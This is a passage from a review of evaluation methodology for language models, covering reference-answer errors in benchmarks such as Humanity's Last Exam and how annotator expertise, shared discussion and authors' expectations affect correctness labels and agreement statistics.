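Together these removals come to 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 12%. This figure includes ambiguous questions and leaves out answers that the researchers corrected and kept, so it is not an exact error rate. The earlier steps had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which tend to have more faulty reference answers. Removing the 145 questions raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised it to 58.4.

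Audits have found more errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI analysis. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depends on the assumed maximum number of load cycles.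 The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

The exam's selection process helps to explain these rates. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe testing each proposed question on leading language models and rejecting it if the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong stored answer passes this test easily, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. If 3% of 70,000 attempts had a wrong stored answer that no model matched, all 2,100 would have passed and made up 16% of the 13,000. Expert reviewers then had to catch these errors, but according to The Decoder they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

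Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists checked each question and its stored answer, several language models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions only repaired the question's wording or the worked solution, and the experts could not settle the uncertain cases either way, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain cannot all be counted as having wrong answers.

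The researchers then tested language models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The scores of the seven models in their results table rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points, and their ranking did not change. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%, and GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because language models helped find the errors and suggest repairs, and experts who saw the models' answers may have been influenced by them.

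### A choice that reversed with the labels

Feng and colleagues mainly studied how label errors affect a practical decision. A language model can output a probability that its answer is correct, but these raw probabilities are often unreliable. Developers can adjust them with a rule fitted on labelled answers. They compare candidate rules by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label, with "correct" counted as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. Developers adopt the rule with the lowest score, so their choice depends on the labels.

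In a pilot study, two language models answered 300 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The researchers fitted and chose the confidence rules using only exact-match labels, then had people label the held-out answers. On the 141 answers that people judged correct or incorrect, the chosen rules were better than raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored against exact-match labels, but worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when scored against the human labels.

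For example, exact match rejected one correct answer. Raw confidence in that answer was 1.00, and an adjusted rule lowered it to 0.72. With the wrong label, the squared errors are 1.00 for raw confidence and 0.52 for the adjusted rule, so the adjusted rule has the lower error by 0.48. With the right label, they are 0 and 0.08, so raw confidence has the lower error by 0.08. The wrong label shifts the comparison by 0.56, twice the difference between the two confidences.

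Wrongly rejecting a correct answer favours the rule with the lower confidence in that answer. All of exact match's errors in the pilot were of this kind, so they tended to add up rather than cancel out. If a system showed users only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, then for every 100 answers the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers than raw confidence, and only eight more wrong ones.

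The effect was much weaker when the researchers repeated the procedure with 255 new questions. The adjusted rule again did better under exact match, by 0.121. Raw confidence again did better under the human labels, but only by 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The interval excludes zero only if the 32 refusals count as failures. The pilot establishes that wrong labels can reverse a choice, but the repeat gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

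Both experiments used exact-match labels, which are much worse than EVOUNA's human labels. Feng and colleagues also tried the human labels. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, rate its confidence in each of the 998 EVOUNA answers, fitted the rules with EVOUNA's labels, and compared the choices. Choosing by EVOUNA's labels led to one adjusted rule, with a Brier score of 0.210, and choosing by the fact-based labels led narrowly to another, with a score of 0.208. The difference is well within sampling error. Choosing by exact match led to a rule that gives every answer the same confidence, and its Brier score was 0.042 worse.

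About 17% of the EVOUNA labels in this sample were factually wrong, yet using them to choose a rule made the result almost no worse. This is the most relevant evidence that reference-based human labels can be good enough for a decision despite many factual errors. However, it is only one test, and the two leading rules were so similar that choosing the wrong one could hardly have mattered.

### Errors that preserve rankings and errors that distort them

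Researchers also use correctness labels to rank methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. They usually score each method by its AUROC, the probability that it assigns less uncertainty to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUROC of 1.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli and colleagues prove that some label errors leave such rankings intact in expectation. The errors must be independent of the method's uncertainty scores once the true correctness of the answer is fixed. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of those labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. Their result then simplifies to

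measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The multiplier depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every method. If a + b is greater than 1, the errors move all the scores towards 0.5 without changing their order. With Feng and colleagues' rates for EVOUNA, a is 0.956 and b is 0.698, so the multiplier is about 0.65. A method with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.76, and one with 0.80 would score 0.70. The better method still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.065, so sampling error can more easily reverse the order in a small study.

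The proof does not apply if the label errors are related to a method's scores. If a method tends to be confident in answers wrongly marked correct, or uncertain about answers wrongly marked incorrect, its AUROC will be too high. The opposite pattern will make its AUROC too low. Because this bias differs between methods, it can change how they rank.

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length can be related to both grading errors and uncertainty scores. Some automatic graders that count overlapping words penalise long answers. Some uncertainty methods also assign more uncertainty to long answers, because they multiply the probabilities of all the words. When such a grader wrongly rejects a long answer, the uncertainty method appears to have predicted a mistake in the answer. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods under these graders, but it ranked last when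 LLM judges supplied the labels.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, draw the same distinction between random and systematic errors, and show how researchers could exploit it. Perplexity, a method based on the average probability of the words in an answer, ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time across models and question sets when they averaged over several LLM judges. That rose to 44.4% when they chose the most favourable grader for it each time.

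Label errors caused by outdated references are probably related to the model's confidence. A model may be very confident in the correct answer that Columbus is the largest city in Ohio, and a method that reports this confidence accurately will score worse if the answer is labeled incorrect. In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, the error in GPT-5.2's stated confidence on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, which suggests that the model had often been confident in a true answer that contradicted the reference.

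Santilli and colleagues collected human labels to check the automatic graders, but those labels could not have revealed errors in the reference answers. The annotators were told to ignore personal knowledge, do no outside research, and decide only whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. If a reference was wrong, the annotators and the LLM judges would both have graded answers against it.

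In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, published in October 2026, Ilia and Aziz use human labels to measure how automatic graders distort the evaluation of seven uncertainty methods. Scores fell most for the best methods. For Llama 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the best method had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, which fell by an average of 0.11 with good automatic graders and 0.22 with mediocre ones. The worst method had an AUROC of 0.69 with human labels, which fell by only 0.07 and 0.05, respectively.

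Part of this pattern would appear even with independent errors, since they lower scores far above 0.5 the most. But independent errors would not change the order of the methods in expectation, and here the best method dropped to an average rank of 2.3 with the good graders and 4.3 with the mediocre ones. With about 100 answers in each comparison, chance probably accounts for some of the change in rank.

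The researchers had a second annotator label two of their twelve sets of answers to check that their results did not depend on one person's labels. The AUROC values and rankings showed similar patterns with either person's labels. This check is more useful than kappa alone because it tests whether the remaining disagreement affects the conclusions. Their survey of 67 papers suggests that such checks are rare, since only 14 of the 61 papers that used automatic graders compared them with human judgments.

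However, both annotators worked from the same reference answers. If a reference was wrong, both would usually have made the same error, and the patterns would have matched just as well. The check shows that the results hold when the annotator changes, but it does not test whether they would hold if the labels were based on the facts instead of the reference answers.

### What reference-based labels still measure

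EVOUNA's makers could reply that an annotator who rejects "Columbus" because the reference answer is "Cleveland" has followed the guidelines correctly. On this view, the 30% measures the difference between two standards, and calling it the annotators' error rate would be unfair. Feng and colleagues themselves describe their standard as different from EVOUNA's.

The reply is right about what the labels measure, and agreement with references is often worth measuring. If a grader's job is to decide whether an answer matches a list of reference answers, the human labels should follow that list. A fixed list also lets researchers in different years grade systems by the same standard without fact-checking every answer again.

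References are also a good guide to the facts when they are complete and up to date. In Feng and colleagues' pilot data, a simple LLM judge that compared answers with the references had a lower error rate than FactForm when both were scored against the fact-based labels (0.046 versus 0.069, averaged over correct and incorrect answers). The simple judge was also more accurate on the EVOUNA answers labelled correct. FactForm's advantage came from answers that annotators had rejected because of the references.

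But the reply holds only for claims about matching the references. It lets us report that 80% of a system's answers matched them, but not that the other 20% were false. Wang and colleagues described their labels as also assessing factual correctness, and for that purpose the 30% does count as error.

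## Comparisons of expert and non-expert annotators

Feng and colleagues' annotators checked facts about many unrelated subjects, including Ohio and Dame Edna Everage, and nobody could be an expert on all of them. When the questions come from one field, such as medicine or law, researchers can choose between specialists and other people. They usually expect better labels from specialists. Expertise can affect agreement between annotators, which is all that kappa measures, but it can also affect how often their labels are true and how much they demand of an answer before calling it correct.

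### Agreement without knowledge

Suppose 74 of 100 answers to medical questions are correct, 10 are obviously wrong, and 16 contain an error that only a specialist would notice. Two careful non-experts reject the 10 obvious errors and accept everything else. They agree on every answer, so their kappa is 1, but 16% of their labels are wrong. Two specialists each notice 12 of the 16 subtle errors, and both notice nine of them. They disagree on six answers and have a kappa of 0.83, but only 4% of each specialist's labels are wrong.

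Neither non-expert knows enough to notice the errors in the answers, so their labels agree. Searching the web may not help if both find the same plausible but wrong page. The specialists disagree because each catches a few errors that the other misses.

Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies in which people labelled word senses or transcribed speech. Groups of experts and groups of novices both averaged 81% agreement. Groups that mixed the two averaged 78%, a difference that could be due to chance.

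The pattern was clearer for prosodic transcription, which records features of speech such as stress and intonation. Agreement averaged 87% among experts and among novices, but only 78% in mixed groups, a statistically significant drop. Experts and novices apparently worked in different ways, though each group was consistent. Bayerl and Paul ask which group's transcriptions were more correct, but their data are not enough to determine this. Pustu-Iren (2019), in *Investigating Correlations of Inter-coder Agreement and Machine Annotation Performance*, reports a similar result for 1,200 images from historical video. Students agreed less with experts about what the images showed than they did with each other.

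For word senses, experts did agree more than novices (88% against 73%), so the effect of expertise depends on the task. However, most of the "novices" were linguistics students, and the two groups usually came from different studies with different material. None of the studies were about question answering, and the percentages are not corrected for chance.

Training made a larger difference than expertise. Trained annotators averaged 81% agreement, untrained ones 70%, and those with intensive training 86%. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, but intensive training also went with higher agreement within prosodic transcription alone (93% against 83%). Training probably teaches annotators a shared way to settle doubtful cases, which raises agreement whether or not they settle them correctly.

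### Physicians and medical students on the same items

A better comparison has experts and non-experts label the same items. Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) did this in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, using questions about videos of battlefield first aid. Language models had produced the dataset's labels and selected its answers. Two physicians and two medical students, all co-authors, then independently checked 88 items.

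Each item had a "recognition" label naming the procedure in the video, such as wound packing. Most also had three answers quoted from official guidance, one each on doctrine, clinical reasoning, and how to carry out the procedure. The table shows how often each rater marked these correct, along with Gwet's AC1 coefficient for each pair of raters and for all four.

| Material | Physicians: rated correct | Students: rated correct | AC1, physicians | AC1, students | AC1, all four |
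|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 69%, 69% | 93%, 94% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Doctrine | 74%, 91% | 95%, 76% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning | 59%, 92% | 92%, 60% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| How to do it | 68%, 93% | 93%, 41% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

On recognition, the students agreed with each other more closely than the physicians did and accepted far more labels. At least one physician questioned 30 of the 88 labels, and the students accepted 23 of those. The published figures imply that the students disagreed on only about four labels. If a physician had reviewed only those disagreements, the 23 labels would have gone into the dataset without a physician's review.

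The physicians' acceptance rates imply that both of them questioned about 24 of the 30 labels, so they were not disagreeing at random. They also chose "unclear" (20% and 23% of labels) more often than "wrong" (10% and 8%), mainly where the procedure was only partly visible or two devices looked alike. The ratings can't show whether the students missed these ambiguities because they lacked knowledge, or noticed them but applied a different standard, giving the label the benefit of the doubt.

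They also do not prove that the physicians were right. Answers from five language models to the recognition questions provide weak outside support for the physicians. The models matched 79% of the labels both physicians accepted and 65% of those both questioned. This would happen if the questioned labels were ambiguous or wrong, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 28 percentage points.

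The students' higher AC1 is also partly due to the choice of coefficient. The students agreed on about 95% of recognition labels and the physicians on about 85%. But the students accepted nearly everything, so Cohen's kappa would have been lower for them (roughly 0.62) than for the physicians (roughly 0.67).

The other rows of the table do not divide consistently by profession. On instructions for carrying out a procedure, one student accepted 93% of the answers and the other 41%, so the students' agreement was much lower than the physicians'. On clinical reasoning, one physician and one student each accepted about 60%, while the other physician and the other student each accepted 92%. Agreement among all four was higher than between the two physicians or between the two students, so on average raters agreed more with members of the other profession than with their own colleague. With only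 two people in each group, one strict rater can create a difference that looks like an effect of training. Only one of the physicians had trained in this kind of battlefield care, and as co-authors all four may have known the task better than outsiders would.

### Why experts disagree

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested in *CQA-EVAL* whether the way physicians grade affects how well they agree. The researchers collected three answers to each of 100 real patient questions, one from physicians and one each from the language models GPT-4 and Llama. Six physicians graded the 300 answers, three per answer. They graded both whole answers and up to six individual sentences per answer.

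For correctness, agreement was 0.74 on whole answers and 0.90 on sentences. When the researchers used the sentence grades to judge whole answers, counting an answer as incorrect if any graded sentence was incorrect, agreement was 0.88. Grading a sentence mostly requires deciding whether it is true, but a physician grading a whole answer also has to decide how much one doubtful sentence matters, and colleagues may weigh it differently.

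Rating smaller units of text did not improve agreement on every judgment. Agreement on whether the text was relevant to the question fell from 0.71 for whole answers to 0.32 for sentences, probably because relevance depends on how the sentences fit together. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low under every method (0.24 to 0.43). Physicians judging this have to consider what the answer leaves out.

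Bologna and colleagues calculated these figures using Randolph's kappa, not Cohen's. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement by the number of categories alone, so for yes-or-no labels it is the same as PABAK. The values for correctness correspond to about 83% agreement on whole answers and 93% to 94% on sentences. With sentence grading, the average correctness rating was about 0.97 out of 1. If that means physicians labelled 97% of the material as correct, two people labelling independently at that rate would also agree about 94% of the time. The sentence grades therefore provide little evidence that physicians recognise the same errors.

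The change of method also changed the ratings. When graders rated whole answers, those written by physicians averaged 0.78 for correctness, below GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. When they graded by sentence, the physicians' average rose to 0.99, ahead of both models. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the graders had marked physicians' answers down for being short. If so, the same six experts applied two different standards of "correctness", and each looked fairly reliable. The study shows how to get physicians to agree, but it cannot show whether physicians are needed because it had no non-expert group.

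Experts can also read the same written rule differently. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five researchers in AI for chemistry grade 30 outputs from a drug-discovery assistant. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for whether an output was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity, and whether the assistant had kept to its proper scope. On scope, one expert marked a single output as falling short and another marked 13. The experts could see notes on what each output should include. Like reference answers, these notes gave them a common starting point, which would have helped most with completeness.

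Two studies in law show similar disagreement among qualified people. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six annotators judged whether excerpts from technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act, with three annotators per excerpt. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, just under 0.667, the threshold below which Krippendorff would reject the data. *AIReg-Bench* calls all six "legal experts", although the group could include law students, who might count as novices in another study.

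For *LEXam* (2025), three people with Swiss master's degrees in law scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but an average weighted kappa of only 0.49. Differences in overall strictness lower this form of kappa but not correlation, so the gap suggests that the experts ranked the answers more similarly than they scored them. If they had turned their scores into yes-or-no labels at a fixed pass mark, the stricter experts would have failed more answers even where all three agreed on the ranking.

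Experts may also lack expertise outside their own specialty. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One of them, a specialist in digestive disorders, declined to choose in 22 scenarios, mostly outside that field. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06, partly because the remaining choices nearly all favoured the same simulator. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers kept only the 19 scenarios in which the specialist made a choice. They attribute the disagreement to limited confidence, which is plausible. But dropping every case in which one rater abstained was bound to remove many disagreements, so the rise is weak evidence for their explanation.

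In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied how well the experts knew the subject. Five experts, four of them in computer science, compared long research reports written by AI systems. Two experts comparing the same pair of reports gave the same verdict only 55% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. In a further test, the computer scientists judged reports on questions in or near their own field. All five then judged reports on questions they had written themselves, about topics they knew intimately.

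The experts' preferences matched an LLM judge's in 65% of comparisons on the first set of questions and 57% on the second. When Hwang and colleagues showed them cases where the judge disagreed with them about which passages were relevant, the experts kept their own verdict 15% to 17% of the time on both sets. They switched to the judge's answer more often on the less familiar topics, and called the difference subjective more often on their own topics.

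Experts may see several defensible answers where non-experts see one, and they may be harder for a confident machine to persuade. However, the fall from 65% to 57% is based on 60 and 75 comparisons of different reports, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 9.

Some disagreement depends little on who the annotators are. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students in the field, labelled the texts themselves and collected labels from 165 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less than recent language models did, but they disagreed most about texts that also divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among the researchers, even though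 their knowledge had not changed.

### Non-experts with web access

These studies provide little evidence about accuracy because nobody knew the true labels. GPQA, a question set by Rein and colleagues, comes closer to measuring it. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could search the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

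The figures for answering questions allow a rough estimate of how well the same people would grade answers. Suppose a grader works out an answer and accepts a system's answer only if it is the same option. Suppose also that half of the system's answers are right, and that wrong choices are spread evenly over the wrong options. A grader who can answer 34% of the questions would then label 56% of the system's answers correctly, barely better than chance. A grader who can answer 65% would label 77% correctly. Real graders might do better if a worked solution leads them to the right answer, or worse if a fluent but wrong solution persuades them.

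If an expert and a non-expert could both see the reference answer, they would grade almost identically, because anyone can check whether a system chose option B. The labels would then depend on the expertise of whoever wrote and checked the question.

GPQA's questions are close to a worst case for non-experts relying on search, because they were written to be hard to answer that way. By contrast, a non-expert can find the largest city in Ohio in a minute. The experts' 65% accuracy is also a reason not to treat one specialist's label as the truth. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers often use expert annotations as "gold labels", although these are only a stand-in for the truth.

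### Two reliable panels and one judge

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, November 2026) shows how much the choice of annotators can matter when researchers validate an LLM judge. The study used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

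Both panels' average ratings were reliable. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would mean no random error. Narayanan then had a language model rate the same summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, its ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The second figure means that the model's ratings were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers', not that they were reversed. A researcher with only the expert panel would probably conclude that the model judged summaries fairly well, while one with only the crowd panel would probably conclude that it was useless.

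A weak judge does not explain the result. When Narayanan replaced the smallest judge model with one 64 times larger, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's ratings did.

Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. Despite their high reliability, the crowd ratings were almost useless for finding the best system.

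The reliability of a panel's ratings limits how strongly they can correlate with the truth. For coherence, this limit was high for both panels, at 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowdworkers. But the two panels' coherence ratings had a correlation of only 0.04 with each other, so they cannot both be close to the same truth. If the experts' ratings reached their limit, the crowdworkers' correlation with the truth could be at most about 0.49, and if the crowdworkers' ratings reached theirs, the experts' could be at most about 0.45. These correlations do not show which panel, if either, was near its limit.

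Narayanan did not identify the cause of the split or claim that either panel was right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The experts' higher agreement therefore came from the procedure as well as from any expertise.

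The study also concerns the quality of summaries, not the correctness of answers. Coherence is more open to interpretation than whether Columbus is the largest city in Ohio, so two panels grading short factual answers would probably differ much less. The risk of such differences is more serious for long answers to medical or legal questions, because annotators have to decide what matters as well as what is true.

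### Choosing annotators for the question

Trained non-experts with search access are probably good enough to grade answers to short questions that a reputable source answers directly. The main risks are outdated sources, ambiguous questions and haste, and a doctorate does not protect against any of them. Clear rules and more time per answer would probably help more than using experts. This conclusion rests partly on the nature of the task, because none of these studies had specialists and trained non-experts grade the same short answers against known correct answers.

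Experts are most needed when an answer depends on technical reasoning or on a detail that an outsider would not think to check. In GPQA, non-experts with plenty of time and unrestricted web access did little better than guessing. Adding more non-experts would not solve this, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

In law, and in parts of medicine, experts may disagree because more than one answer is defensible. Non-experts might agree more, but only because they miss the difficulty. Using several experts and publishing their separate labels makes sense here, since a single expert's label may mostly reflect that person's strictness. Grading smaller units can help when the disagreement is about facts, as it did in *CQA-EVAL*, but not when annotators must judge an answer as a whole.

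Researchers sometimes want the non-expert's standard. Bayerl and Paul recommend novices for studies of how ordinary speakers interpret language. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people with moderate expertise may be better than deep specialists for checking an LLM judge meant to imitate general users. A patient, for example, can say whether an answer was easy to follow but may not know whether the dose in it was safe.

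Expert labels can be inexpensive. Bologna and colleagues paid physicians 25 US dollars an hour, and grading a whole answer took about four minutes, so labels from three physicians cost roughly five dollars per answer. Verifying a single claim from scratch in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* cost 7.50 dollars. However, Bologna and colleagues hired through a freelance platform and acknowledge that some credentials could have been outdated, overstated or false.

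If specialists cannot label everything, non-experts can label all the answers and specialists can check a sample, including answers on which the non-experts agreed.

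## Authors who label the answers in their own study

The people who grade the answers are often the researchers running the study. Wang and colleagues did all of EVOUNA's labelling themselves, so they didn't have to hire paid annotators. Both annotators in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* were also its authors. Researchers usually care about the task and understand it well. But they also know each other, the purpose of the study and the result they hope for, and any of these can make two authors agree when two strangers would not.

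### What the second annotator could see

A second label adds little evidence if the second annotator starts from the first label. Suppose the second annotator copies the first annotator's label on half of the answers and judges the rest independently. This halves the disagreements and leaves chance agreement about the same, so a kappa that would have been 0.70 with fully independent labels rises to 0.85.

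In describing EVOUNA's agreement check, Wang and colleagues do not mention whether the second annotator could see the first labels.

Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, tested ten models on 600 multiple-choice questions about historical objects from India. A program graded the answers, and two of the authors "independently annotated" a random 10% of them to check it. Their kappa was 0.92 with each other, and 0.85 and 0.84 with the program. But they had to mark whether the program had scored each response correctly, which is hard to do without seeing its score. Even if neither author saw the other's labels, both probably saw the program's score before labeling, which could have raised their agreement.

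The authors did not simply accept the program's scores. The models answered about 40% of the questions correctly on average. At that rate, the three kappas imply that the authors disagreed with each other on about 4% of responses and jointly rejected the program's score on 5% or 6%. Multiple-choice answers also leave little room for disagreement, so the kappa might have been nearly as high if the authors had not seen the program's scores.

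Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, measured how well four language models respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their labels concern human rights rather than correctness, but raise the same problem. Two authors wrote 1,124 questions and divided the models' 4,496 responses between them, marking each response as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. Each then drew a sample of 135 responses that the other had labelled and labelled them again. At least a third of the sample had to be misaligned, so drawing it required knowing the first labels. Raad and colleagues do not report hiding those labels before the relabelling.

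They report a weighted kappa of 0.801, which treats confusing "aligned" with "partially aligned" as only a quarter as serious as confusing "aligned" with "misaligned". The two annotators chose the same label for 81.9% of the responses. If a third of the sample was misaligned and the rest resembled the full dataset, the unweighted kappa would be about 0.70.

### Unwritten rules and shared definitions

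According to Artstein and Poesio, the basic assumption of agreement studies is that data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree. Krippendorff, whose account they draw on, adds the condition that outsiders must be able to reproduce the coding from written instructions. The chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement* similarly requires annotators to follow written guidelines, so that the labels depend on knowledge that other people can acquire, and to work independently.

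Authors can easily fail the first requirement without noticing. EVOUNA's guidelines require an exact date for some questions and accept a decade for others. Two colleagues who have discussed a dozen such questions will probably agree on the next one, even if they never write down a rule. Their discussions raise kappa without necessarily making the labels worse, and may make them more consistent, but a new team with only the guidelines would agree less often. Wang and colleagues published only part of EVOUNA's guidelines, so a new team would not have all of them.

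An LLM judge agreed with 95.1% of EVOUNA's labels, which gives a rough idea of how much those labels depend on such private understandings. The second annotator's agreement averaged about 97.5% over the whole dataset. The judge, which could not have taken part in the authors' conversations, disagreed with the labels about twice as often as the second annotator, but still rarely. Some of its disagreements must also have been its own mistakes, so unwritten rules probably account for only a small part of the annotators' agreement.

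Annotators who wrote the guidelines know what they meant by an ambiguous rule, which raises kappa compared with outsiders. Both will also apply any mistake in their own definition of a correct answer, which can bias the labels.

One of the human rights questions asked whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics. Three of the models said yes, and the annotators labelled all three responses misaligned. They reasoned that heavier patrols lead to more arrests, which then seem to confirm the statistics. Another human rights expert might accept such patrols under some conditions. The two annotators were less likely to disagree with each other about this because they had written the questions together and designed half of them to expose hidden misalignment.

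Authors who write their own labelling instructions can still disagree on the labels. Nakamura and colleagues wrote the instructions for their 14 political science tasks with the help of a language model, then labelled the texts without discussing difficult cases. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.80 on only one task and below 0.40 on seven. Some of the low values came from rare labels, but the authors also disagreed on many texts.

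When the authors clarified the vague instructions for one task and relabelled its texts, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had seen the texts before, so familiarity may have helped. But several language models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed with the authors much more, reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the written rules, which outsiders could use too.

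### Discussion before the calculation

In the worked example of calculating kappa, two annotators disagreed on 16 of 200 answers and had a kappa of 0.83. If they had talked beforehand and settled 12 of the 16, kappa would have been about 0.96. Settling those 12 by coin toss would have raised kappa just as much without making the labels more accurate on average. Discussion can improve the labels when one annotator has overlooked something, but it can also make them worse if the more senior person prevails.

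*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents. Its 32 trained annotators worked in pairs to code 118 papers, filling in 34 fields for each. Fifteen free-text fields had a kappa of 1.00. Liu and colleagues explain that the text in these fields was entered by consensus, so the values do not estimate independent reliability.

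The median kappa was 0.94 across all the fields, but 0.87 across the 14 strictly categorical ones. The survey team reconstructed the coders' original labels from a log of disagreements, counting a pair of labels as agreeing if the log had no entry for it. If two coders settled a difference before anyone logged it, the released data would show a match.

EVOUNA also reports a kappa of 1.00 for FiD's answers to TriviaQA. Clear-cut quiz questions could easily produce this figure, but so could annotators who discussed the answers before recording their labels, and Wang and colleagues do not describe their procedure in enough detail to rule this out.

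### Knowing the hypothesis or the system

Suppose two equally good systems each answer 100 questions. Each system gives 45 clearly right answers, 45 clearly wrong ones and 10 borderline ones. Two annotators who don't know which system produced which answer each accept a random half of the borderline ones. They agree on about 95% of the answers, their kappa is about 0.90, and both systems score about 50%.

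Now suppose both annotators know the systems' names and expect the first system to do better. They accept all 10 of its borderline answers and reject all 10 of the other system's. Kappa rises to 1.00, and the first system appears to lead by 55% to 45%. A shared expectation can therefore both bias the labels and raise kappa. If only one annotator had this expectation, that person's labels would show the same false lead, but kappa would stay at about 0.90.

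The EVOUNA annotators who labelled GPT-4's and Bing Chat's answers had also collected them from the systems' websites, so they knew which system they were grading. None of the five systems was their own, which makes favouritism less likely. They did have a reason to be lenient, because EVOUNA argues that exact match underrates systems, and lenient labels would make exact match look worse. But Feng and colleagues found that the annotators rejected true answers much more often than they accepted false ones. If the authors' expectations affected the labels at all, the effect must have been small compared with that of the reference answers.

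The authors' expectations could have had more influence on the agreement figures. Wang and colleagues use the second annotator's scores to show that people grade answers better than GPT-3.5 does, so high human agreement supported their case. If the authors had discussed difficult answers, the second annotator would have known things that GPT-3.5 did not. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussion for this reason when they compared people with language models. They had the opposite incentive, because they expected language models to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is easier to confirm if people agree poorly.

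In the human rights study, four of the five authors work at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which developed Fanar, one of the four models tested. Fanar had the lowest share of responses labelled misaligned, at 10.2%, compared with 11.2% for ChatGPT, 35.8% for Gemini and 42.1% for Grok. Raad and colleagues do not report hiding the models' names from the annotators.

Nothing in the results suggests that the annotators favoured Fanar. Fanar refused or evaded 12.5% of the questions, which left fewer responses that could be misaligned. When GPT-4o-mini later judged the responses, it agreed with the human labels about as well for Fanar as for the other models. However, this comparison left out partially aligned responses, where leniency would be hardest to detect. These made up 27% of Fanar's total, more than for any other model. For example, on the police patrols question, Fanar supported targeted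 policing but warned against racial profiling, and the annotators labelled its response partially aligned.

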